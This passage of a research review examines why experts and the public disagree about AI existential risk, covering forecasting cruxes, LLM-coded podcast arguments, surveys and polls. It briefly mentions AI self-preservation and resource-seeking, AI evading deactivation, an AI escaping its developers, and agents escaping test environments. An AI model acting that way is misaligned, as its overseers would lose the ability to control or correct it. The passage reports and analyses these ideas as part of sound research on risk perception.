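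Even the best cruxes explained little of the disagreement. The METR question removed about 5% of it for the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues say in one place that a single crux could explain 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups, but that range comes from the other measure, which is how much of a participant's own uncertainty their best question would remove. That figure was 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

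Several cruxes together could explain more. If ten cruxes each removed 5% of the disagreement that remained, they would remove about 40% in all. But real cruxes overlap, and the institute didn't ask for estimates that assumed several events at once. So its results show that no single question it tried would settle much, but they don't show how much disagreement would remain after all of them were answered.

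The two groups also wanted to know different things. Each group's most informative crux for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic gave no weight to whether alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants took such a change as a sign of important new evidence, and were not simply following people they trusted. Either way, such a crux doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade them.

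Questions about some popular subjects of debate had no value to the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release. This was partly because of how the questions were worded. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but a question about four published demonstrations of this had no value, perhaps because some participants thought such papers were easy to produce.

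The answers are also noisy. Participants answered the METR question twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long one. The skeptics' median probability of a catastrophe, given that finding, was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. With eleven people in each group, one or two changed answers can move a median a lot.

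The answers also don't show what an event would cause. If a government passed strict AI rules, for example, the rules might make AI safer, but politicians might have agreed to them because something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have considered both possibilities, so a participant who would be more worried after the rules passed might still want the government to pass them.

### What can resolve before 2030

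Most of the questions have a deadline in 2030. They can resolve "yes" early if the event happens, but they can't resolve "no" until the deadline. The question about superforecasters can't resolve early either way, because it is about what they will say in 2030.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't settle the METR question by itself. An evaluator would have to conclude that AI has all three abilities, including evading deactivation, and breaking into a company's systems doesn't demonstrate all three.

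The five alignment researchers in the other question are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares, Nanda and Christiano still sounded very worried in autumn 2026. But the question is about a change in their estimates, so answering it requires a comparable earlier figure from each researcher. Someone who went from 90% to 45% would count as having halved their estimate, but someone who had said 5% all along would not.

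### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer time. At a participant's suggestion, it asked about a cluster of bad outcomes from AI. The cluster included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. These were the median probabilities:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
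|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% and report that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. If you add up the skeptics' medians for the three periods instead, you get nearly 40%, and the two groups agree almost completely. The two figures for the skeptics differ because medians taken separately don't have to be consistent with each other.

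Most of this agreement comes from the wider range of harms. The concerned group's estimate was more than a hundred times the skeptics' for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for at least one of the bad outcomes by then. The skeptics even thought a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI was more likely (4%) than the concerned group did (2%). But the groups still disagreed strongly about mass death, not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The concerned group gave AI a 32% chance of killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave it 1%.

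Most of the remaining disagreement disappears over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

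The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. A few important tasks might still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. The median skeptic also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, either because it cost too much or because they collectively decided not to, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Asking the two groups only when AI will match human abilities would not have revealed this disagreement.

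Many skeptics found their own estimates concerning. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

### What counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous abilities in practice.

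Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One said nobody could tell without knowing whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects. If its members trust long arguments only when the subject is AI risk, they may be making an exception for a belief they are attached to.

Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. AI has never wiped out humanity, so a skeptic can point to history, but someone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. A third accepted this explanation but thought the difference still counted against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records who had little to lose by changing their minds.

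The third reader's point is strong, but the way the participants were chosen weakens it. The institute picked skeptics who had stayed below 1% through months of debate in the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. The concerned participants had also stuck to their views, and staff at a foundation worried about AI had helped choose them. Neither group gave way, but this is weaker evidence about the arguments than it would be if the institute had picked people at random.

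### Taking recorded arguments apart

An adversarial collaboration needs opponents who are willing to spend weeks on it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, avoid this by using arguments that people have already made in public. Their material is nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They sort the premises of each argument into five types:

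| Type of premise | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | something is or was the case | Formal verification of software never reaches 100% certainty (Roman Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | something will be the case | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (Yann LeCun) |
| Causal | one thing leads to another | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) |
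| Definitional | what something means or amounts to | Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | something is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI (Andrew Huberman) |

Language models do nearly all of the analysis. They first summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers and makes the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, which the models sorted by topic and labelled optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.

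The models then compare optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. They first check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they look for premises that contradict each other, then check whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it wouldn't, Koçak and colleagues call it a root.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy, who hold the two extreme positions in the first section's table, appeared on the podcast in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them by developing it step by step. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between their arguments, three of them roots:

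| Type of root | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people |
| Causal | Good AI systems can counter rogue ones | An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance |

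The other four contradictions depend on the forecast. For example, LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe over decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more. If they agreed about how AI will develop, they might also agree about which comparison fits.

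This is much more useful than knowing how far apart their estimates are, because it gives a researcher specific claims to investigate. But the causal and factual roots rely on the same premise from Yampolskiy, so they may be one disagreement counted twice. The two conclusions also may not contradict each other. Someone could think that engineers will probably manage the risks of AI, as they manage those of nuclear power, without thinking that anyone can guarantee safety forever.

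Koçak and colleagues say that the two don't disagree about values, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is surely right, but neither extracted argument has a value judgment among its premises, so comparing them couldn't have revealed a disagreement about values even if there were one.

### Existential risk, work and companionship

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing pairs in which both came from the same person. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs.

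Koçak and colleagues did the same for AI's effects on work and on human relationships, including companionship with chatbots. The table gives the average make-up of the root disagreements in each debate:

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Work | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
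| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Causes and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk. Facts make up 39% of the premises in these arguments but 19% of the roots, while forecasts make up only 11% of the premises but 26% of the roots. Optimists and pessimists use similar mixes of premises, so the study doesn't support the idea that one side argues from evidence and the other from values.

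In the debate about work, nearly half of the root disagreements are about forecasts. Optimists mostly argue that new jobs have replaced old ones before and will again. Many pessimists reply that this time machines are taking over mental work too. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee disagree in the usual way, about whether machines are already replacing workers on a large scale and about whether they will. Both questions should become easier to settle as employment figures come in.

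Values matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact. If they disagree about whether comfort from a machine is worth as much as comfort from a person, measuring loneliness better won't settle the disagreement.

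Koçak and colleagues note that Huberman doesn't dispute Kuyda's measurements, but that doesn't mean he agrees with them. He was talking about dating, and their episodes were more than 250 apart. Only 26% of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about relationships contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk, so many of the speakers on relationships may have been discussing different things.

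Values may cause no more disagreement in this debate than their share of the premises would suggest. Evaluative premises are 25.6% of all premises about relationships and 29.6% of the roots, but the 95% interval for this four-point difference runs from −9 to +17 points.

### How far to trust the coding

The 9,182 pairs are a much smaller sample than they seem because they come from only 193 conclusions. Each conclusion appears in roughly a hundred pairs, so one unusual argument can affect many comparisons. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs, and the main results on existential risk still hold. For example, causal roots exceed causal premises by 11.5 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 16.9.

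Resampling can't show whether podcast guests argue like other people. Fridman invites many scientists and technology executives, who may prefer to talk about mechanisms and predictions. A study of sermons or parliamentary speeches might find more disagreement about values. The comparisons also mix guests from 2018 and 2026, so two people could seem to disagree about the state of AI when each was right at the time.

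Two doctoral students checked whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly. They first did the task themselves for 30 summaries, then reviewed the models' versions, and had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains of reasoning. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but the students didn't check the later step, in which the models marked which premises contradict each other and labeled each contradiction with a type of disagreement.

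Some decisions in that step are doubtful. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI designed to win human intimacy as a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction. The models coded this claim as a factual premise and his disagreement with Mark Zuckerberg about it as factual. Many readers would call the claim a value judgement. If the models often code value judgements as factual, values play a larger part in these debates than the table shows.

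The five types also leave out disagreements about what counts as evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about AI destroying humanity are unscientific because nobody can test them, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI might escape from its developers. The models coded one root of their disagreement as factual and the other as causal. But Andreessen might accept that each of Yudkowsky's steps is possible and still refuse to base a forecast on them, much as the skeptics of 2023 refused to base theirs on theoretical arguments.

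Koçak and colleagues see the institute's project as independent support for their finding that disputes about AI risk aren't mainly moral. The support is limited because the institute asked for probabilities, and a study of differences in probability tends to miss moral disagreement.

Finally, the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse expressed reasoning and make no claim about private reasoning. In the 2023 project, both groups expected to learn a great deal from their peers' changes of mind. Podcast guests might leave out this kind of influence, since few people would tell an interviewer that they believe in AI risk because their colleagues do.

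Extraction can find possible cruxes in the arguments of people who would never join an eight-week project, and forecasts can then show whether those cruxes matter. LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about gradual progress is too vague to forecast, but one of the institute's questions comes close to it. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best results in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month. The median concerned participant gave this a 15% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and nearly all participants thought such a fall would be a bad sign. LeCun and Yampolskiy could each estimate the probability of the same event, and the probability of extinction if it happened.

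## Testing whether knowledge or values explain the split

By the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both groups could list each other's main arguments, though their estimates had barely moved. Many AI researchers, however, have never come across the arguments for AI risk, and might worry more if they had. Or people may judge AI by values they already hold, such as a general distrust of new technology, in which case learning more would change little.

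### What experts know about AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out how much they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

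Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and also rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Some 63% of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which makes the experts look less informed than they were.

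People who knew less about the safety concepts tended to be less concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field describes two opposing views. In the "controllable tool" view, AI will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These are the average ratings for some of the statements, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

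| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

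Certain beliefs tend to go together in the answers, but this doesn't show that experts fall into two camps. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements, one from each view. The groups also hardly differed on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. Since 70% of the academics knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, some of them evidently accepted the idea without knowing its name.

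People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less with the claim that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23 among 111 people, with a 95% interval from about −0.40 to −0.05. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but a correlation of this size means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement.

### Does learning cause concern?

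Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are concerned, and half of them read up on AI safety, while only a tenth of the other 800 do. If the reading changes nobody's mind, 56% of the 180 readers will be concerned, compared with 12% of the 820 non-readers.

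A career in AI safety can also make people both more knowledgeable and more concerned. Every average for the safety researchers in Field's results is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages seem to come from seven people. Suppose these seven averaged 3.5 for familiarity with instrumental convergence on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone else averaged 1.2, and the standard deviation was 1.3. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Repeating the analysis without the seven would show how much of the −0.23 correlation depends on them.

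What people know about also matters. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about machine learning, which would be odd if technical knowledge in general made people worry. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,094 people and found that those who felt readier for new technology and for AI saw less risk in AI. These attitudes, together with age and gender, accounted for only 6% of the variation in perceived risk. Being comfortable with AI goes with slightly less concern, and knowing the arguments of people who fear it goes with slightly more, but neither result shows whether the comfort or knowledge came before the level of concern.

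Growiec and Prettner nevertheless cite Field as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to safety arguments than others. Field says only that unfamiliarity may explain much of the skepticism. He also ran a small experiment that addresses the question more directly.

Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but no text had a significant effect. Field thinks this is a sign of how firmly people hold their worldviews.

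The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. If their answers varied as much as the answers before the reading, the margin of error for the difference between two texts would be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be more precise, but the experiment could still easily have missed a small effect.

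### Headlines about extinction

Larger experiments have found small effects. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

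The main aim was to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as bias and misinformation. Participants rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing a harm ("capability"), how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of tests. A low value means such a difference would rarely arise by chance.

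| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
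| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about 6–7% of the length of the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3% of the length and wasn't significant after the correction. The best evidence for distraction was the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, but it narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger Study 3.

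The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the tests would, on average, give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The capability question has a drawback for studying optimists and pessimists, because someone may become convinced that AI could cause human extinction while still thinking it very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first study that their question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each. The effects they report for existential risk are on answers to the capability question, so they don't show how much the headlines would have changed a participant's P(doom). Participants also answered in the same survey that showed them the headlines, and the change may not have lasted.

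The distraction argument also concerns funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individual readers but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts any of these.

Making people think AI is more dangerous may not make them act either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction haven't produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of them work for campaign or communications organisations, so their advice is about what mobilises the public, which may differ from what changes people's estimates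 of the risk.

### An hour with the argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied a Harvard event that lasted about an hour and gave its audience much more to learn from than a headline does. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, a Harvard physicist put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

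The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven bands and the median moved up by one. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
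| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We should expect this if information changes people's estimates, since someone who already knows the arguments learns little from hearing them again. The fall among the experts is weak evidence, because it comes from two people.

But other explanations also fit. The study had no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. People may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high.

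The event also doesn't show that knowing more generally raises people's estimates. Before it began, familiarity with the arguments was unrelated to people's estimates. Afterwards, the more familiar people tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. If a talk by Yann LeCun had lowered the newcomers' estimates by 12 points, we should conclude from both events that newcomers are easy to persuade. Nobody seems to have tried such a talk, though it would be inexpensive. Confidence rose most among people with little familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but an hour of argument from either side might have had the same effect.

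### Four values

Values could explain why people who hear the same arguments react differently. In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). They measured four values with four questions each, and asked these questions before mentioning AI so that opinions about AI wouldn't affect the answers.

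Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. Risk aversion here means avoiding risks in everyday life. Techno-skeptics feel uncomfortable with new technology and suspect the motives of those who develop it.

As expected, members of the public who were more skeptical of technology were less supportive of using AI, and those who were more individualistic were more supportive. Egalitarian and risk-averse people were also generally more supportive, although both groups usually distrust new technologies. Egalitarians may have hoped that automated systems would treat people more fairly than human officials do.

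To find out how much the four values matter together, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their full statistical model with one in which values had no direct effect on attitudes to AI. These are the shares of the variation among the public that each model explained:

| Attitude | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
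| People should use AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Someone should manage AI carefully | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Adding values to the model at least doubled the share of variation it explained for every attitude except support for using AI. Values added almost nothing there because the model already accounted for whether people expect AI to benefit them, and those who do nearly always support its use. The model fitted support for use less well, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise some caution about those figures.

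Part of the effect may be circular. One of the four statements used to measure techno-skepticism was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and another expressed worry about where technology is leading. Someone who agrees with these because of what they have read about AI has given their opinion of AI twice. In the model, values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse. A good fit can't confirm this, because a model with the causal direction reversed might fit just as well.

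Values also don't fully explain why the students liked AI more than the public did. The students were less skeptical of technology and more egalitarian, which would make them more favourable to AI. But they were also less individualistic and less risk-averse, which should have made them less favourable.

Their careers might have given them a reason to think well of AI. They rated self-driving cars and automated labour as more beneficial to society than the public did, but rated recommendation systems, which earn their industry a great deal of money, as slightly less beneficial. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call the evidence for such self-serving reasoning mixed.

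None of the five attitudes is an estimate of harm. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and supported its use less, but were also less willing to have the government regulate it. Values may therefore explain the policies people want without explaining how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Faith in science and temperament

A much larger study points to an attitude closer to everyday optimism. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, who answered whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Across all the samples, the best predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology are making the world better, and this belief was among the leading predictors in each sample.

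Broader values predicted much less. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven profiles by their values and social position, leaving out their answers about AI. The share with a favourable view ranged from 49.1% in one profile to 62.2% in another. Even if respondents were split evenly between those two profiles, profile would account for less than 2% of the variation in answers.

The same value could also be linked to opposite views of AI in different groups, which a worldwide average would hide. In one largely secular profile, the most secular people were more favourable to AI, but in a profile of people who trust institutions and join civic groups, the most secular people seemed to be less favourable.

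The question about science, like the statements about techno-skepticism, overlaps with the question about AI, since AI is one of the technologies people may think of when they answer. The study is also a preprint that no journal has reviewed.

A related attitude is support for the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it is safe. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, experience, and innovation* that Americans' concern about AI varied with their support for this principle and with their trust in science.

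Evidence about temperament is limited. Flanders and Nungsari mention earlier studies that connect general attitudes to AI with personality, and one that links trust in other people to positive views and distrust of companies to negative ones. None of the studies in this section measured both people's scores on the Life Orientation Test and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The nearest measure is the question about everyday risk in the 2021 survey, where more cautious people were more supportive of AI, the opposite of what we would expect if pessimism about AI simply came from a gloomy temperament.

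A survey of about 200 people could fill this gap. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2 between hopefulness and estimates of extinction risk, though a correlation of that size would leave 96% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

### The public's own reasons

Researchers can also ask people why they aren't worried. In a one-sentence statement published in May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

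Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new online sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories. A comment could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
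| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Lack of knowledge could explain some of these answers. Several people wrote that AI can do only what humans program it to do, which isn't how modern systems work. But answers about control, lack of capability and lack of a body together account for at most 14.4% of those who disagreed. More people might change their minds after learning about recent progress. One person concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close because they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably.

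The most common reason is about priorities, and much of it may be a reaction to the wording. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and others said climate change was more urgent. Someone could hold either view and still give extinction from AI a 10% chance. David Moss, who wrote up the study, pointed out in the discussion below it that the median estimate in an earlier survey was 15%, and that only 13% of people gave extinction no chance.

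People may also not know their own reasons. Rethink Priorities warns that some of the explanations may be rationalisations, and that some people would still disagree if their stated objection disappeared. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of those who say "people will control AI" a good explanation of why control might fail. If they drop the objection but still reject the statement, the objection probably wasn't their reason.

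A reader of the study suggested that people may instead ask themselves what others like them believe, and that most of those who warn about AI are "nerdy white men". Moss replied that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, though people may still take their views from friends or political leaders.

### Comparing the explanations

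Information seems to have its largest effect on people new to the subject, and it explains much less of the split between experts. In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, about six times the effect the headlines had on a scale of the same length. The skeptics of 2023 spent a median of 80 hours working on the arguments and their estimates still stayed near 0.1%, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain their position.

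Values explain who expects AI to be beneficial and who wants rules for it better than knowledge does. The large studies of values didn't collect estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, so we don't yet know whether values explain those estimates too.

To compare the two explanations directly, a researcher could ask people whether technology makes the world better or worse, and then give a random half of each group a balanced account of the arguments about AI risk. These invented results show the mean estimate of extinction by 2100 in three possible outcomes:

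| | Believe technology makes the world better | Believe it makes the world worse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the account | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| With it, if ignorance explains most of the split | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| With it, if information moves everyone equally | 7% | 19% | 12 points |
| With it, if values affect how people read the arguments | 3% | 22% | 19 points |

In the third row, the account raises everyone's estimate by three points but does not explain why the two groups differ. In the last row, both groups learn the same facts and end up further apart. Researchers who reported only the average change there would find a rise of 2.5 points, assuming the groups were equally large, and might wrongly conclude that the account had made everyone slightly more concerned.

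## Measuring how experience of technology changes views

People can read an account of the arguments in a few minutes, but they live with new technology for years. Someone who distrusts AI may have seen social media make a friend miserable, caught a chatbot inventing facts, lost work as a translator, or heard about the break-in at Hugging Face. People learn different things about AI from these experiences, some of which have little to do with extinction.

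### What each experience can teach

People who lived through the effects of social media have seen how companies and governments behave when a profitable technology does harm. Those who think the response was too slow may expect the same with AI. But social media gives little evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

Using AI shows people what today's systems do well and badly. A programmer whose tools improved greatly in two years may reasonably expect fast progress. Two years of helpful answers are weaker evidence that AI is safe, because the worst scenarios involve systems that nobody has used yet.

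People who lose work to AI learn that it can do their job and that their employer is willing to replace them. Their experience is evidence about how fast AI is improving and who benefits from it, but not about whether it will stay under control. Many more people fear losing work to AI than have lost it, and their fear may come entirely from the news.

Incidents in which AI agents escape their test environments are the most relevant to whether people can control AI. But most people know about them only second-hand, and people can draw opposite conclusions from the same incident, as they did from the Hugging Face break-in.

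What people learn from a technology's social harms can still change their estimates of extinction risk. Suppose Nadia thinks AI will cause extinction only if someone builds a system that people can't control (10%) and governments then fail to stop it in time (30%), so she puts the risk of extinction at 3%. Her experience of social media convinces her that governments are slow, so she raises the 30% to 60%, and her estimate doubles to 6%. Emil also goes from 30% to 60%, but he gives an uncontrollable system a chance of only 1 in 10,000. His estimate doubles too, from 0.003% to 0.006%, and he remains about as unworried as before.

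The public also distinguishes between these harms. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. At least 32% therefore saw a high risk of job losses but not of extinction.

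### Five years of polls

Most evidence about changing views comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster puts the same question to a new sample each time. Pew Research Center (2026) has done this six times since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the answers by age. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

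| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Overall concern has hardly changed since, because opposite shifts in different age groups cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

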